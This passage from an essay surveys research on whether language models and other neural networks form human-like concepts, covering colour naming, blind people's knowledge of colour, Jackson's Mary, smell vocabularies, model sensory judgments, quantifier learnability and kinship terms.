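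A network without language or needs comes closest to human categories, but this may not be strong support for the natural-category view. The pictures consist of red, green and blue values, and the human model also calculates its categories from these values. A network that has to rebuild pixels must preserve these values, so it may match the human model for that reason alone. A network given data from dozens of narrow wavelength bands would be a much better test.

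The ranking also depends on the measure. Igali and Shamoi report that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with people's similarity judgements, partly by unsupervised alignment, and found the closest match in CLIP, which learns to pair pictures with captions. In Igali and Shamoi's own tests on photographs, networks trained with captions represented the colour of the main object better than that of the background, while masked autoencoders represented both about equally well. The caption-trained networks seem to have learned this difference from the captions, whose writers are more likely to mention a red car than a grey road.

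### Agents that invent colour words

Researchers have also built artificial agents that develop colour categories from scratch by playing language games. Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme published a well-known example in 2005. These agents have no human text to copy, so their categories must come from their senses, their task and the way they learn.

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, began by showing that a system can divide the human colour space efficiently without arriving at human categories. They generated 800 artificial vocabularies by placing category centres at random and assigning each colour chip mostly to the category with the nearest centre. These vocabularies tended to be more efficient than real languages, yet 38% of them were unlike any language in the World Color Survey.

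They then tested whether agents would do so if they both talked to each other and taught the next generation. The agents were small neural networks, one a speaker and the other a listener:

1. The speaker learns from 300 examples of colours and words that the previous speaker produced, and the listener learns from the speaker.
2. The two play a game. The speaker names a colour, and the listener picks the chip it takes the speaker to mean. The reward is $e^{-0.001d^2}$, where *d* is the distance in CIELAB between the two colours. A guess 10 units away earns about 0.90, while one 50 units away earns about 0.08.
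3. The speaker names another 300 colours, which become the examples for a new pair of agents.

After up to 250 generations, the vocabularies were efficient and tended to resemble human ones. When Carlsson and colleagues started the process with efficient vocabularies that did not look human, it usually made them more human-like. The process also did better than the information bottleneck alone with three-word vocabularies, and most of those it produced resembled real ones.

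Teaching without the game produced vocabularies that were often too simple, and about 6% of them had a single word for everything. The game without new generations produced vocabularies that were too complex. The first result may help to explain why three of the four language models in Imel and Zaslavsky's chains ended up with simple vocabularies, since the models only learned from one another and never had to make themselves understood.

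These agents had no bodies and no culture apart from their own, which counts against a strict version of the embodied view. But the researchers gave them human vision by using CIELAB for both their input and their reward. They also used Zaslavsky and colleagues' estimate of human needs to decide how often each colour came up. The experiment therefore shows that human-like colour words can develop from human vision and human needs without a human life, but it leaves open whether agents with other sensors would develop them.

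Agents can also start with human colour words and then stop using them as people do. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained agents on about 12,000 colour names that English speakers had used to pick out one of three colours. The agents then practised with each other and were rewarded for choosing the right colour. The researchers measured how far the typical example of each word moved from the human one in the CIELAB colour space. They also scored each category for convexity. A category is convex if every colour between any two of its members also belongs to it, as you would expect of "green". The score is the share of colours within the category's outer boundary that belong to it.

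| Training | Correct choices | Convexity | Distance from human examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human names only | 87% | 0.60 | 10 |
| Then practice with 1 listener | 94% | 0.24 | 40 |
| Then practice with 30 listeners | 92% | 0.31 | 49 |
| The same, with more examples of rare words at the start | 92% | 0.37 | 38 |
| English speakers | – | 0.32 | – |

With practice, the agents understood each other better, but their use of colour words moved away from human usage. An agent with a single partner could use "green" for several unconnected patches of colour, as long as the partner learned to expect it. With more listeners, such private arrangements became harder and the categories more compact, but the words moved even further from human usage. English speakers' categories scored only 0.32 for convexity, so the agents' categories were less unusual in shape than in location.

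Supporters of the social view could cite this as an illustration. Learning from people kept the agents' "green" close to ours, and when only other agents rewarded them, they could communicate successfully without human categories. Language models that learn mainly from one another's output might drift in the same way, although they start with far more human text than these agents did.

### The colour of mathematics

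People also use colour words for things that have no colour, such as anger or envy. In *Statistical or Embodied?*, Douglas Guilbeault, Ethan Nadler and colleagues asked people and GPT-3.5 to choose colours for emotions, academic subjects, numbers and made-up words. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?*, the participants included more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men. GPT-3.5, a text-only model, answered each question more than 100 times.

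For each term, around 20% to 40% of the people in each group chose the same colour out of 12, compared with 8% by chance. People and GPT-3.5 both associated mathematics with blue. For the made-up word "gricker", people most often chose grey, but GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly chose green. Colour-blind and colour-seeing people agreed with each other much more than either group agreed with GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with opposites. When the researchers asked which colour was the opposite of mathematics, people most often chose pink and GPT-3.5 purple. Guilbeault calls its answers "often nonsensical". The researchers also asked for explanations, this time including professional painters, who were the most likely to explain unfamiliar colour metaphors by referring to experience.

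Guilbeault takes the results as evidence that the body plays a role in how people understand colour words. In an AIhub interview, *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), he argues that if colour-blind people understood these words only through statistical patterns in language, their answers should have been closer to the model's, but they were closer to other people's. He suggests that colour-blind people draw on their emotions, their experience of sound and whatever colour they do see.

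This argument is reasonable, but there are other explanations for the difference. Colour-blind people grow up in the same homes and schools as everyone else, and hear the same jokes about pink and blue. Pink is not opposite blue on the colour circle, so people who chose it for mathematics may have been thinking of a cultural association, such as the colours of baby clothes. A text-only model could learn that association too, and a better one than GPT-3.5 might have done so. "Gricker" raises the same problem as the Italian invented words, because models receive both in chunks of letters.

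It is also difficult to compare one model with a crowd, because a hundred answers from GPT-3.5 are more like one person answering a hundred times than a hundred people answering once. If at most 40% of people chose the most popular colour for a word, someone who firmly believed that "gricker" was green would be in the minority, but nobody would conclude that she lacked human experience of colour. To show that GPT-3.5 was outside the human range, the researchers would need to compare its answers with those of individual people across many words. Its trouble with opposites is harder to dismiss, because there it often failed to give coherent answers about its own associations.

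The embodied view is more convincing for figurative uses of colour words than for the naming experiments. Someone who asks for a green towel only needs it to be correctly identified, which models without eyes can often do. But a poet who calls an afternoon green relies on what readers will feel or remember, and measuring distances between colours in CIELAB can't test whether a model has understood her.

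## What a missing sense takes away from a concept

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke tells of a blind man who worked hard to find out what colour words mean and announced that he understood "scarlet". When a friend asked what it was, he said it was "like the sound of a trumpet". Locke concluded that definitions cannot teach anyone what the name of a simple sensation means. *Aligning sensations* points out that sighted people also call red "loud" or "blaring", so the comparison makes some sense, but someone who had only the comparison would know very little about scarlet.

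Locke was probably right that the man did not know what scarlet looks like, but he might still have understood the word. Psychologists have since tested how much people born blind know about colour.

### Colour without sight

In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman reported that a blind girl named Kelli knew at four that physical objects have colours and that only eyes can detect them. Locke had supposed that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might instead think "yellow" described their texture.

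Kelli also understood "look". When Landau and Gleitman told sighted children in blindfolds to look up, the children tilted their faces towards the ceiling. Given the same instruction, Kelli kept her head still and raised her hands. If they told her to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they said she could look, she ran her hands all over it. For Kelli, looking meant exploring a thing with the best sense she had for doing so. This conception is unusual but sensible, and she knew that other people used their eyes.

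According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many adults who were born blind also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They even share some associations with sighted people that seem to come from perception. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. They probably learned this association from language, since they had no experience of either colour.

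Blind people know less about the colours of particular things than sighted people do, and make less use of what they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour to group them. A sighted shopper uses yellow to find bananas and judge whether they are ripe, while a blind shopper can rely on shape, firmness and smell, so she has little reason to think about their colour.

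*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. In the first three columns of figures, 1 means perfect agreement about which animals belong together and 0 means none. The last column is roughly the chance that two sighted people described an animal's pile with the same word.

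| Animals sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | One blind person and sighted group | One sighted person and sighted group | Same word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on the colour of animals, even though sighted people found colour the easiest part of appearance to put into words. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. Kim and colleagues think that they mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they treated bats as having the texture of mammals but the shape of birds. This method works badly for colour, because close relatives such as polar bears and grizzlies can have different colours, and very different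 animals such as pigs and flamingos can both be pink.

Blind people do much better on why things have their colours than on what those colours are. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked about 20 blind and 20 sighted adults what colour things were, and how likely two things of the same kind were to match. The blind participants agreed much less with one another about the colours. But both groups thought two lemons were more likely to match than two cars. Both also knew that stop signs, unlike most manufactured things, are likely to match, because a stop sign's colour matters to its function.

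Blind and sighted participants gave almost the same answers about invented objects, for which nobody could have memorised a colour. They also gave similar kinds of explanation for the colours of real things. So a blind person who has learned to attach the word "yellow" to "banana" can also use it to draw conclusions about things nobody has described to her. A supporter of conceptual-role theory would count this as having much of the concept.

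### Blind people and language models

A blind person and a language model differ in ways that matter, so these results may not mean that a text-only model could understand colour equally well. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Many colours help a fairy-tale book appeal to children but do little for a manual.

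Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated with those of the sighted group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person. GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of individual blind and sighted people at about 0.50. The study used an earlier version of GPT-4 that accepted only text. Hauptman and colleagues describe it as trained only on text, but other researchers say GPT-4 also learned from images.

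The explanations differed more than the numbers. One sighted person said the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person said that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 wrote that most of the manuals it had "seen" had a base colour, another colour for accents and black text. It presumably learned to talk this way from people who had looked at manuals.

Blind people and models also have almost opposite strengths. Hauptman and colleagues report that in one earlier study only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white, while every sighted participant did. GPT-4 can name the colours of aardvarks and axolotls. It was trained on far more text than any person could read, and can retain more of it. It remains unclear whether GPT-4 works out colours from the reasons for them, as blind people seem to, or draws on similar answers in its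 training text.

More text about colour does not always help a model learn what colour things are. Some smaller models give green as the colour of bananas, because people mention unusual colours more often than usual ones and rarely bother to write that a banana was yellow. Blind people do not seem to be misled in this way.

A blind person also has senses that a text-only model lacks. She can feel that a black car left in the sun is hotter than a white one, and she knows from her own experience what smells and pain are like. Her brain may also make up for some of the loss. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the part of the brain that normally handles vision also responds to language in people born blind, which may give them extra capacity for understanding difficult sentences. The evidence from blind people therefore shows that a person can know a great deal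 about colour without sight, but not that a learner could manage without any senses.

### Mary and the word "red"

Someone might accept all this and still think that blind people lack the concept "red", because they have never seen it. The usual example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, who in 1982 imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision there. Jackson thought that when she left the room and saw something red, she would learn what it is like to see red. He concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* mentions that he thought the same style of argument applied to taste, hearing and bodily sensations.

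Mary is much less deprived than a text-only model. She can see black, white and grey, and in a well-lit room she sees them with the same cones she will later use to see red.

Many philosophers who think that all facts are physical reply that Mary gains a new concept instead of learning a new fact, and that this concept lets her think in a new way about something she already knew. They call it a phenomenal concept, one that a thinker can have only after a certain kind of experience. If "red" expresses a phenomenal concept, a machine without experiences cannot have that concept, however well it uses the word.

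Derek Ball argues in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009) that social externalism rules this out. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. "Red" expresses the concept that English speakers use to think about red.
2. People can acquire a concept by learning the word from their language community, even if they know little about what it refers to.
3. Mary learned "red" from English speakers while she was still in her room, so she already had the concept.
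4. Having the concept therefore does not require seeing red.

On this view, seeing red changes Mary's conception of it. She adds an example and a memory to her textbook knowledge, but she still thinks about red with the same concept. This would explain how, when she says "So that's what red looks like," she can be answering a question she asked herself in the room.

Defenders of phenomenal concepts can reply that "red" expresses two concepts, a public one that any English speaker can have and a phenomenal one that only people who have seen red can have. On this view, Mary had the public concept in her room and acquired the phenomenal one when she left.

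The reply makes some ordinary agreement harder to explain. Suppose that Mary, still in her room, says that seeing red is a conscious experience, and a friend who has seen red says the same. They seem to agree. But if the friend is using the phenomenal concept, they have different thoughts. If he is using the public one, he isn't using the phenomenal concept even though the remark seems ideally suited to it. He might have both thoughts at once, which sounds odd but may be the best answer. The people in Loar's example had two ways of thinking about one stockbroker, so perhaps someone who has seen red can have two ways of thinking about that colour.

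Both sides of the dispute can agree that Mary understands "Rashes are usually red", so it matters less for communication than it first appears. She could give good advice about a rash over the telephone. Shown unlabelled red and green squares, she might not be able to tell by looking which was which, but she could find out with a spectrometer. A machine with the public concept could understand as much of a conversation about red as she does.

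### How languages describe the other senses

English speakers have many words for colours and write about them often, so colour may be easier to learn from text than other sensations. English speakers find smells much harder to name, though not everyone does.

In *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages* (2018), Asifa Majid and colleagues asked speakers of 20 languages to describe the same colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells, and found 13 different rankings of the senses. English speakers who tasted a bitter liquid called it "salty", "sour", "mint" and "like earwax", among other things, while all the Farsi speakers used the Farsi word for bitter. Speakers of most languages agreed little on how to describe smells, but speakers of Umpila, an Australian Aboriginal language, agreed more about smells than about anything else. Siwu, spoken in Ghana, has many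 words that imitate or depict textures.

Majid and the linguist Niclas Burenhult had already reported in 2014 that speakers of Jahai, hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, named smells about as consistently as colours. Jahai has about a dozen words for kinds of smell. One applies to petrol, smoke and bat droppings, and another to a bloody smell that attracts tigers.

To test whether living in a rainforest, with its many smells, explains a good vocabulary for smells, Majid and Nicole Kruspe compared two groups who live in the same kind of forest on the Malay Peninsula and speak related languages. The Semaq Beri, who hunt and gather, named smells as easily as colours. The Semelai, who grow crops, found smells much harder to name. The forest alone cannot explain this difference, and both groups presumably have similar noses. Their ways of life are a more likely explanation, just as people's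 needs help to explain differences between colour vocabularies.

Tests of what language models know about smell are hard to interpret because the models learn mostly from English and other widely written languages, whose speakers rarely agree on how to describe smells. Speakers of Jahai agree more, but very little text exists in their language. If a model does badly with smell, the reason may be that English speakers leave so much out, rather than that words cannot convey smells.

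### Six kinds of sensation

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much OpenAI's GPT models had learned about sensations. The researchers described two stimuli to a model, such as the frequencies of two musical notes, and asked it to rate their similarity. Each prompt included three examples with people's answers. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with human data. For pitch and consonants, they also measured how closely people's ratings agreed with one another.

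| Type of sensation | Highest correlation reported for a model | People with other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | – |
| Colour | 0.84 | – |
| Consonants | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Taste | 0.54 | – |
| Timbre | 0.42 | – |

The lower scores are not necessarily failures. People do not agree very closely about consonants either, so the consonant score of 0.57 is nearly as high as the human data allow. The scores for taste and timbre (the quality that makes a violin sound different from a trumpet playing the same note) are harder to judge because there is no similar figure for how closely people agree about them.

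The stimuli in the loudness test were eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels, so a model with no knowledge of hearing could do well by subtracting one number from the other. This makes the loudness result less impressive. Subtraction does not explain the pitch result as easily. Western listeners find two notes an octave apart especially similar, even though notes in between are closer in frequency, and the models' similarity ratings also rose exactly at the octave. In an octave, one frequency is double the other, and GPT-4's explanations of its ratings often included this fact.

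The models might have matched the frequencies to tables of musical notes, which are common online. Marjieh and colleagues tested this by shifting each frequency slightly, so that it no longer matched any standard note. GPT-4's ratings still correlated with people's at 0.95. A model does not seem to need numeric codes for colour. When the researchers replaced the colour codes with names, such as "amber", the correlation was 0.79. When they used only words that people associated with each colour, it fell to 0.53.

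Taste is a better test of what words can convey, because GPT-3.5, a text-only model, had only descriptions such as "sugar", "quinine" and "salt-sugar". The human data recorded how often people mistook one taste for another, which depends on the tongue as well as vocabulary. The model reached 0.54, so English text contains some information about which tastes are alike, but the model's order was far from the human one.

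### Which features of concepts models miss

A concept like "flower" involves several senses at once. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used ratings of about 4,400 English words to compare models with people. They divided 18 features of the words into three groups:

- seven general features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is;
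- six sensory features, such as how much people experience it by smell or touch;
- five features of movement, such as how much people experience it through actions of the hands, legs or torso.

When the researchers asked models how much they experienced things, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much people experience them instead. For each feature, they compared how closely a model's answers matched a person's with how closely two people's answers matched. The table shows the number of features for which they found no good evidence that the model's match was worse.

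| Model | Training | General (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models did not reach the human level on any feature of sensation or movement. This is some of the best evidence for the embodied view, especially because the same models did well on some other features. Xu and colleagues suggest that text describes movements less often than sensations, or that people learn about movements mainly by making them.

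The first explanation seems likely for at least some of the results. The test requires a model to judge how much people experience a rose by smelling it, not what a rose smells like. Someone who had never smelled anything could answer correctly after hearing people talk about roses. Similarly, a man born without legs can know that kicking involves the legs. But few people ever write down how much they use their torso when they deal with flowers, so a model might do badly on that question because it has seen so little text about this.

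Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on images had an effect. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely linked to vision, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of a feature's link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Performance on touch also improved, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough.

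Marjieh and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the same two GPT models. GPT-4's advantage over earlier models was no larger for colour than for pitch, taste or consonants, so they attributed the advantage to better training on text. When they showed GPT-4 pictures of colours instead of colour codes, its ratings were no closer to people's.

These findings are compatible, since pictures could help a model learn which things people mostly see without changing how it compares two shades. But another result from Xu and colleagues suggests that images were not the main reason for GPT-4's success. For taste, the gap between how well the model matched people and how well people matched one another was 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 for GPT-4. For smell, the gap shrank from 2.26 to 0.30. Photographs contain neither tastes nor smells, though they may show people eating and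 sniffing things. Gemini also learned from images but did not reach the human level on any sensory feature.

GPT-4 was therefore probably a better learner, in addition to having more kinds of data, and comparing two commercial models cannot separate these causes. A fair test would require training two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without. Xu and colleagues collected their main results from models of 2023 and early 2024. DeepSeek-V3, a later model they added as a check, performed about as well as GPT-4.

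### A machine that predicts smells

A language model learns about smells from what people write, but another kind of machine starts from the chemicals. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (2023), Brian Lee, Emily Mayhew and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how people would describe a molecule's smell:

1. The network receives the molecule as a diagram of its atoms and the bonds between them.
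2. It predicts which words, such as "floral", "minty" or "beefy", people would use for the smell.
3. Training adjusts the network to match existing descriptions of about 5,000 molecules from collections made for the perfume and flavour industries.
4. The network's internal numbers for each molecule then serve as its position on a map, where molecules with similar smells should be close together.

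Predicting a molecule's smell from its structure is difficult because small changes to a molecule can change its smell completely, while molecules with very different structures can smell alike. To test the network, the researchers asked 15 trained people to rate the smell of 400 molecules that the network had not encountered, using 55 words. For 53% of the molecules, the network's prediction was closer to the panel's average than the typical panel member's ratings were.

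People disagree a lot about smells, so a program that predicts the average can beat most individuals, as with the invented Italian words. Beating them doesn't mean that the network smells better than a person. The network also handles one molecule at a time, whereas the smell of coffee comes from a mixture of hundreds.

It does not smell things in the ordinary way either, since it never takes in any air. Someone has to tell it which molecule is present. But it has information about how the molecule's atoms are joined, which people cannot get by sniffing. It is therefore a good example of a system that applies human words on a non-human basis.

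For single molecules, the network reaches the first grade of sharing, the same verdicts. It also partly reaches the second, because its map was better than standard chemical descriptions at predicting how similar people would judge two smells to be. The map's similarity structure may not be only human. Wesley Qian and colleagues reported in 2023 that it also predicted responses to smells in many other animals, and that molecules close together on the map were often separated by a few chemical reactions in living things. This supports the natural-category view for smell more than one might expect, since animals with different noses could benefit from detecting the same processes, such as ripening or decay.

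It is less clear whether the network's "beefy" refers to the same thing as a person's. Cappelen and Dever could say that training on human labels tied the output to the smell, as it tied SmartCredit's output to being high risk. But the network was trained to predict what people would say, so its output might refer to their descriptions instead. The network also fails Evans's requirement that a thinker be able to combine concepts freely, because it cannot represent that the beefy smell is coming from next door or that it was stronger yesterday. A language model can write both of these things, but it could not tell from the molecules alone whether anything smelled beefy unless it had learned some chemistry.

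Connecting a system that identifies smells to one that uses language would give a machine that could identify a smell and talk about it, but there is no reason to think it would experience the smell. It might still tell a tenant that the air in her hallway contained molecules that most people describe as rotten, and that her neighbours would probably call it a stench. She could find this useful even if the machine experienced nothing, but she might want to know whether it understood why she was upset.

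## How limits of memory shape word meanings, and whether an interpreter needs them

People also share a narrow limit on how much they can hold in working memory, which stores information for a few seconds while they use it, as when a waiter carries an order to the kitchen. This limit may have shaped words that are not tied to sight, hearing or any other sense, such as "all", "few" and "uncle".

Limited memory could affect word meanings in three ways. People may fail to learn words with complicated meanings, a simple vocabulary may take less effort to store, and listeners may have to process each word before the next few arrive. Only processing directly involves holding things in mind for a few seconds, so we may learn little about working memory from evidence about learning or storage.

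### How much people can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind, such as the digits of 9170312. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that someone treats as a single unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who finds each group familiar.

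The two numbers differ partly because they describe different conditions. Cowan's limit, which *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* gives as four plus or minus one, applies when people get as little help as possible from long-term memory and grouping. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented people from silently rehearsing a list. The participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together. Capacity also varies with the material, from about eight digits and nearly six concrete words to four or five colours and only one or two shaded cubes.

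Vocabulary is stored in long-term memory, which is far larger than working memory, so we shouldn't expect languages to have four or seven words for everything. Xie and Alanwar report that a 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words, not counting different forms of the same word. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Miller himself was also cautious about whether it was more than a coincidence that the number of chunks people can recall is about the same as the number of categories they can tell apart.

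Words reduce the load on working memory, because a familiar word can be held as a single chunk however complicated its meaning. "Uncle" takes up less room than "brother of one of my parents". This is a reason to have words for things people often mention, but it doesn't explain why some meanings seem never to get a word.

### Meanings that are easy to learn

If many guests drank red wine, then many guests drank wine. "Many" is upward monotone, which means that a true sentence stays true when a broader description replaces "drank red wine". "Few" is downward monotone, which means that a true sentence stays true when the description becomes narrower, so if few guests drank wine, then few drank red wine. "At least six or at most two" is neither, as the table shows for different numbers of wine drinkers.

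| Guests who drank wine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least four | false | false | true | true | true |
| At most three | true | true | false | false | false |
| Exactly four | false | false | true | false | false |
| At least six or at most two | true | false | false | false | true |

Barwise and Cooper's generalisation allows simple words for the first two meanings. It also allows one for "exactly four", which joins two monotone meanings, "at least four" and "at most four", with "and". The last meaning has a gap in the middle, and under the generalisation no language has a simple word for such a meaning. The Polish word *kilka*, which dictionaries usually define as between three and nine, fits the generalisation because its range has no gap.

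Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that languages lack words whose meanings have gaps, such as a single word for "at least six or at most two", which excludes three to five, because such words are harder to learn. In 2019 they tested this on neural networks that read a sequence one item at a time. Each network received a sentence with an invented word, such as "gleeb of the dots are red", and a series of objects, and classified the sentence as true or false. Feedback on each answer adjusted the network. Each network learned "at least four" and "at least six or at most two" together, under invented names. In 30 trials, the networks regularly reached 95% accuracy sooner on "at least four". They also learned "at most three" faster than the meaning with a gap.

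The meaning with a gap also requires counting higher and remembering two thresholds, so these comparisons can't show that monotonicity itself matters. Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld addressed this in 2025 by testing a much wider range of meanings. Less monotone meanings tended to be harder for the networks to learn. A rival explanation is that monotone meanings are simpler to represent, since they tend to have shorter definitions in a formal language. In a follow-up analysis, ease of learning predicted a meaning's monotonicity better than definition length did, although the two predictors are closely related.

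Iterated learning can magnify this preference. In simulations with 300 generations of ten networks each, meanings were random in the first generation but became almost completely monotone under many settings.

There is similar evidence from animals. In experiments with rules about five objects, both adults and baboons had the most trouble with rules that had gaps. The baboons' difficulty cannot have come from knowing words like "all" and "few". The result of a larger experiment with adults in 2026 was less clear. Participants learned "at least three" better than "between three and six" or "an even number", but the advantage of "between three and six" over "an even number" appeared only after the researchers allowed for differences in learning strategy.

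These experiments measured how well learners learned, not how much they could hold in memory. The networks had to carry some information forward as they read each series of objects, but nothing limited them to four chunks. If they still learn the meanings common in human languages more easily than others, a machine may learn "all" and "few" easily for reasons that don't depend on human memory limits. That would make quantifiers one of the less human-centred parts of the vocabulary.

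### Vocabularies that are cheap to store

Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, propose that words for relatives balance simplicity and usefulness. They define each word by rules that use basic relations such as "parent". A vocabulary is simple if it needs few rules, and useful if its words leave little doubt about which relative the speaker means.

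Suppose, for example, that people mention their four grandparents equally often and can define words using only the operations "parent of", "child of", "female", "male" and "or". "Grandparent" takes two operations (parent of a parent), "grandmother" takes three, and "mother's mother" takes four, because it specifies the sex of both the parent and the grandparent. A word that covers two grandparents, such as "grandmother", leaves one bit of uncertainty about which one is meant.

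| Vocabulary | Operations in all its definitions | Bits left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One word for all four | 2 | 2 |
| "Grandmother" and "grandfather" | 6 | 1 |
| "Mother's parent" and "father's parent" | 6 | 1 |
| One word for mother's mother or father's father, and one for the other two | 18 | 1 |
| Four separate words | 16 | 0 |

The mixed vocabulary in the fourth row is a bad choice, because four separate words take fewer operations and identify each relative exactly. Kemp and Regier's full measure counts rules instead of operations and gives more weight to relatives whom people mention more often. Bower reports in *Science News* that they used kin terms from 487 languages. They found that the world's kinship systems come close to the best possible balance between simplicity and informativeness.

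In a commentary published on the same day as Kemp and Regier's study, Stephen Levinson pointed out that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape these systems (Levinson 2012). For example, a community that allows marriage between some kinds of cousin but not others has a reason to give the two kinds different names.

*Simple kinship systems are more learnable* (Smith, Frank and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people learn simple systems of kinship terms more easily. Fifty students were taught 12 invented words for 16 relationships, so four of the words each covered two relatives. The simple system grouped natural pairs, such as brother and sister, while the complex one grouped odd pairs, such as a mother's mother and a father's sister. By the end, students with the complex system made more mistakes when choosing the word for a relative, but the two groups did not clearly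 differ in how well they understood the words.

The students' mistakes made the systems simpler. Both groups ended up with about ten words instead of twelve, and the average word left 0.53 bits of uncertainty, up from 0.33 at the start. Learning therefore seems to favour simplicity even when it makes words less useful, so the pressure to be informative probably comes from conversation. However, the students learned the words over 160 trials, so the task mostly tested long-term memory.

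A more recent analysis removes limits of memory from the calculation. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, adapted the information bottleneck to kin terms in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. They dropped the speaker's uncertainty, which the colour version includes, because people rarely confuse two members of their own family. They then proved that

$$L=H-C+D$$

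Here *L* is the information lost in communication, *H* is the listener's uncertainty before anyone speaks, *C* is the information the speaker's words carry about the relative, and *D* is the extra loss if the listener misjudges how the speaker uses words. For an ideal listener, *D* is zero, and Le and colleagues count the vocabulary as optimal.

All four languages were optimal in this sense, but so is any vocabulary with an ideal listener. In the grandparent example, *H* is 2 bits. "Grandmother" and "grandfather" carry 1 bit and lose 1 bit, as do the two words of the mixed vocabulary, so the result does not explain why languages have words like "grandmother" and not the mixed ones. Le and colleagues also trained pairs of neural networks to invent kin terms, and these came close to the optimum. This shows that the networks communicated well, but not that they grouped relatives as people do.

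Kemp and Regier's definitions separate natural groups from odd ones only relative to a choice of basic operations. If "parent of the same sex as" were basic, a word for mother's mother or father's father could be defined in just two operations, as a parent's same-sex parent. This is a version of Goodman's "grue" problem. Different kinship systems might be simple for a machine with different basic relations, even if it had the same memory capacity as a person.

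### Language that a listener can process in time

Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue that listeners face a "now-or-never bottleneck", in which new material quickly wipes out what came before, so the brain has to compress speech as soon as it arrives (abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News in *"Now or Never Bottleneck" Explains Language Acquisition*, 2016). In *A commentary on "The Now-Or-Never Bottleneck"*, Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015) cites further evidence for their prediction that words which depend on each other will usually be close together.

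That prediction is about the order of words, but Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, extend the idea to what words mean. They start from a quantity called predictive information, which is how much a listener has to use from the earlier part of a message to predict the rest as well as possible:

$$E=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(h_n-h)$$

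Here *hₙ* is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who remembers only the previous *n* − 1 symbols, and *h* is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited memory. If remembering one or two symbols reduces uncertainty nearly as much as remembering them all, *E* is small.

Suppose someone reports the results of two coins, each of which lands heads two times in three. In one code, the first letter gives the first coin's result and the second letter gives the second coin's, so knowing the first letter doesn't help predict the second. Another code uses *aa* for two heads, *ab* for two tails, *ba* for heads then tails, and *bb* for tails then heads. After *a*, the next letter is *a* 80% of the time, but after *b* the two letters are equally likely. The listener therefore has to remember the first letter to predict the second well.

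Futrell and Hahn tried every such code for three coins, and those with a separate letter for each coin had the lowest predictive information. But when two of the coins usually landed the same way, the best code expressed their results together, like a single word. They conclude that a language suited to limited memory should combine features that usually occur together into one word and express independent features separately. For example, "cat" combines fur, whiskers and four legs, while the ending "-s" expresses number, which has little to do with those features.

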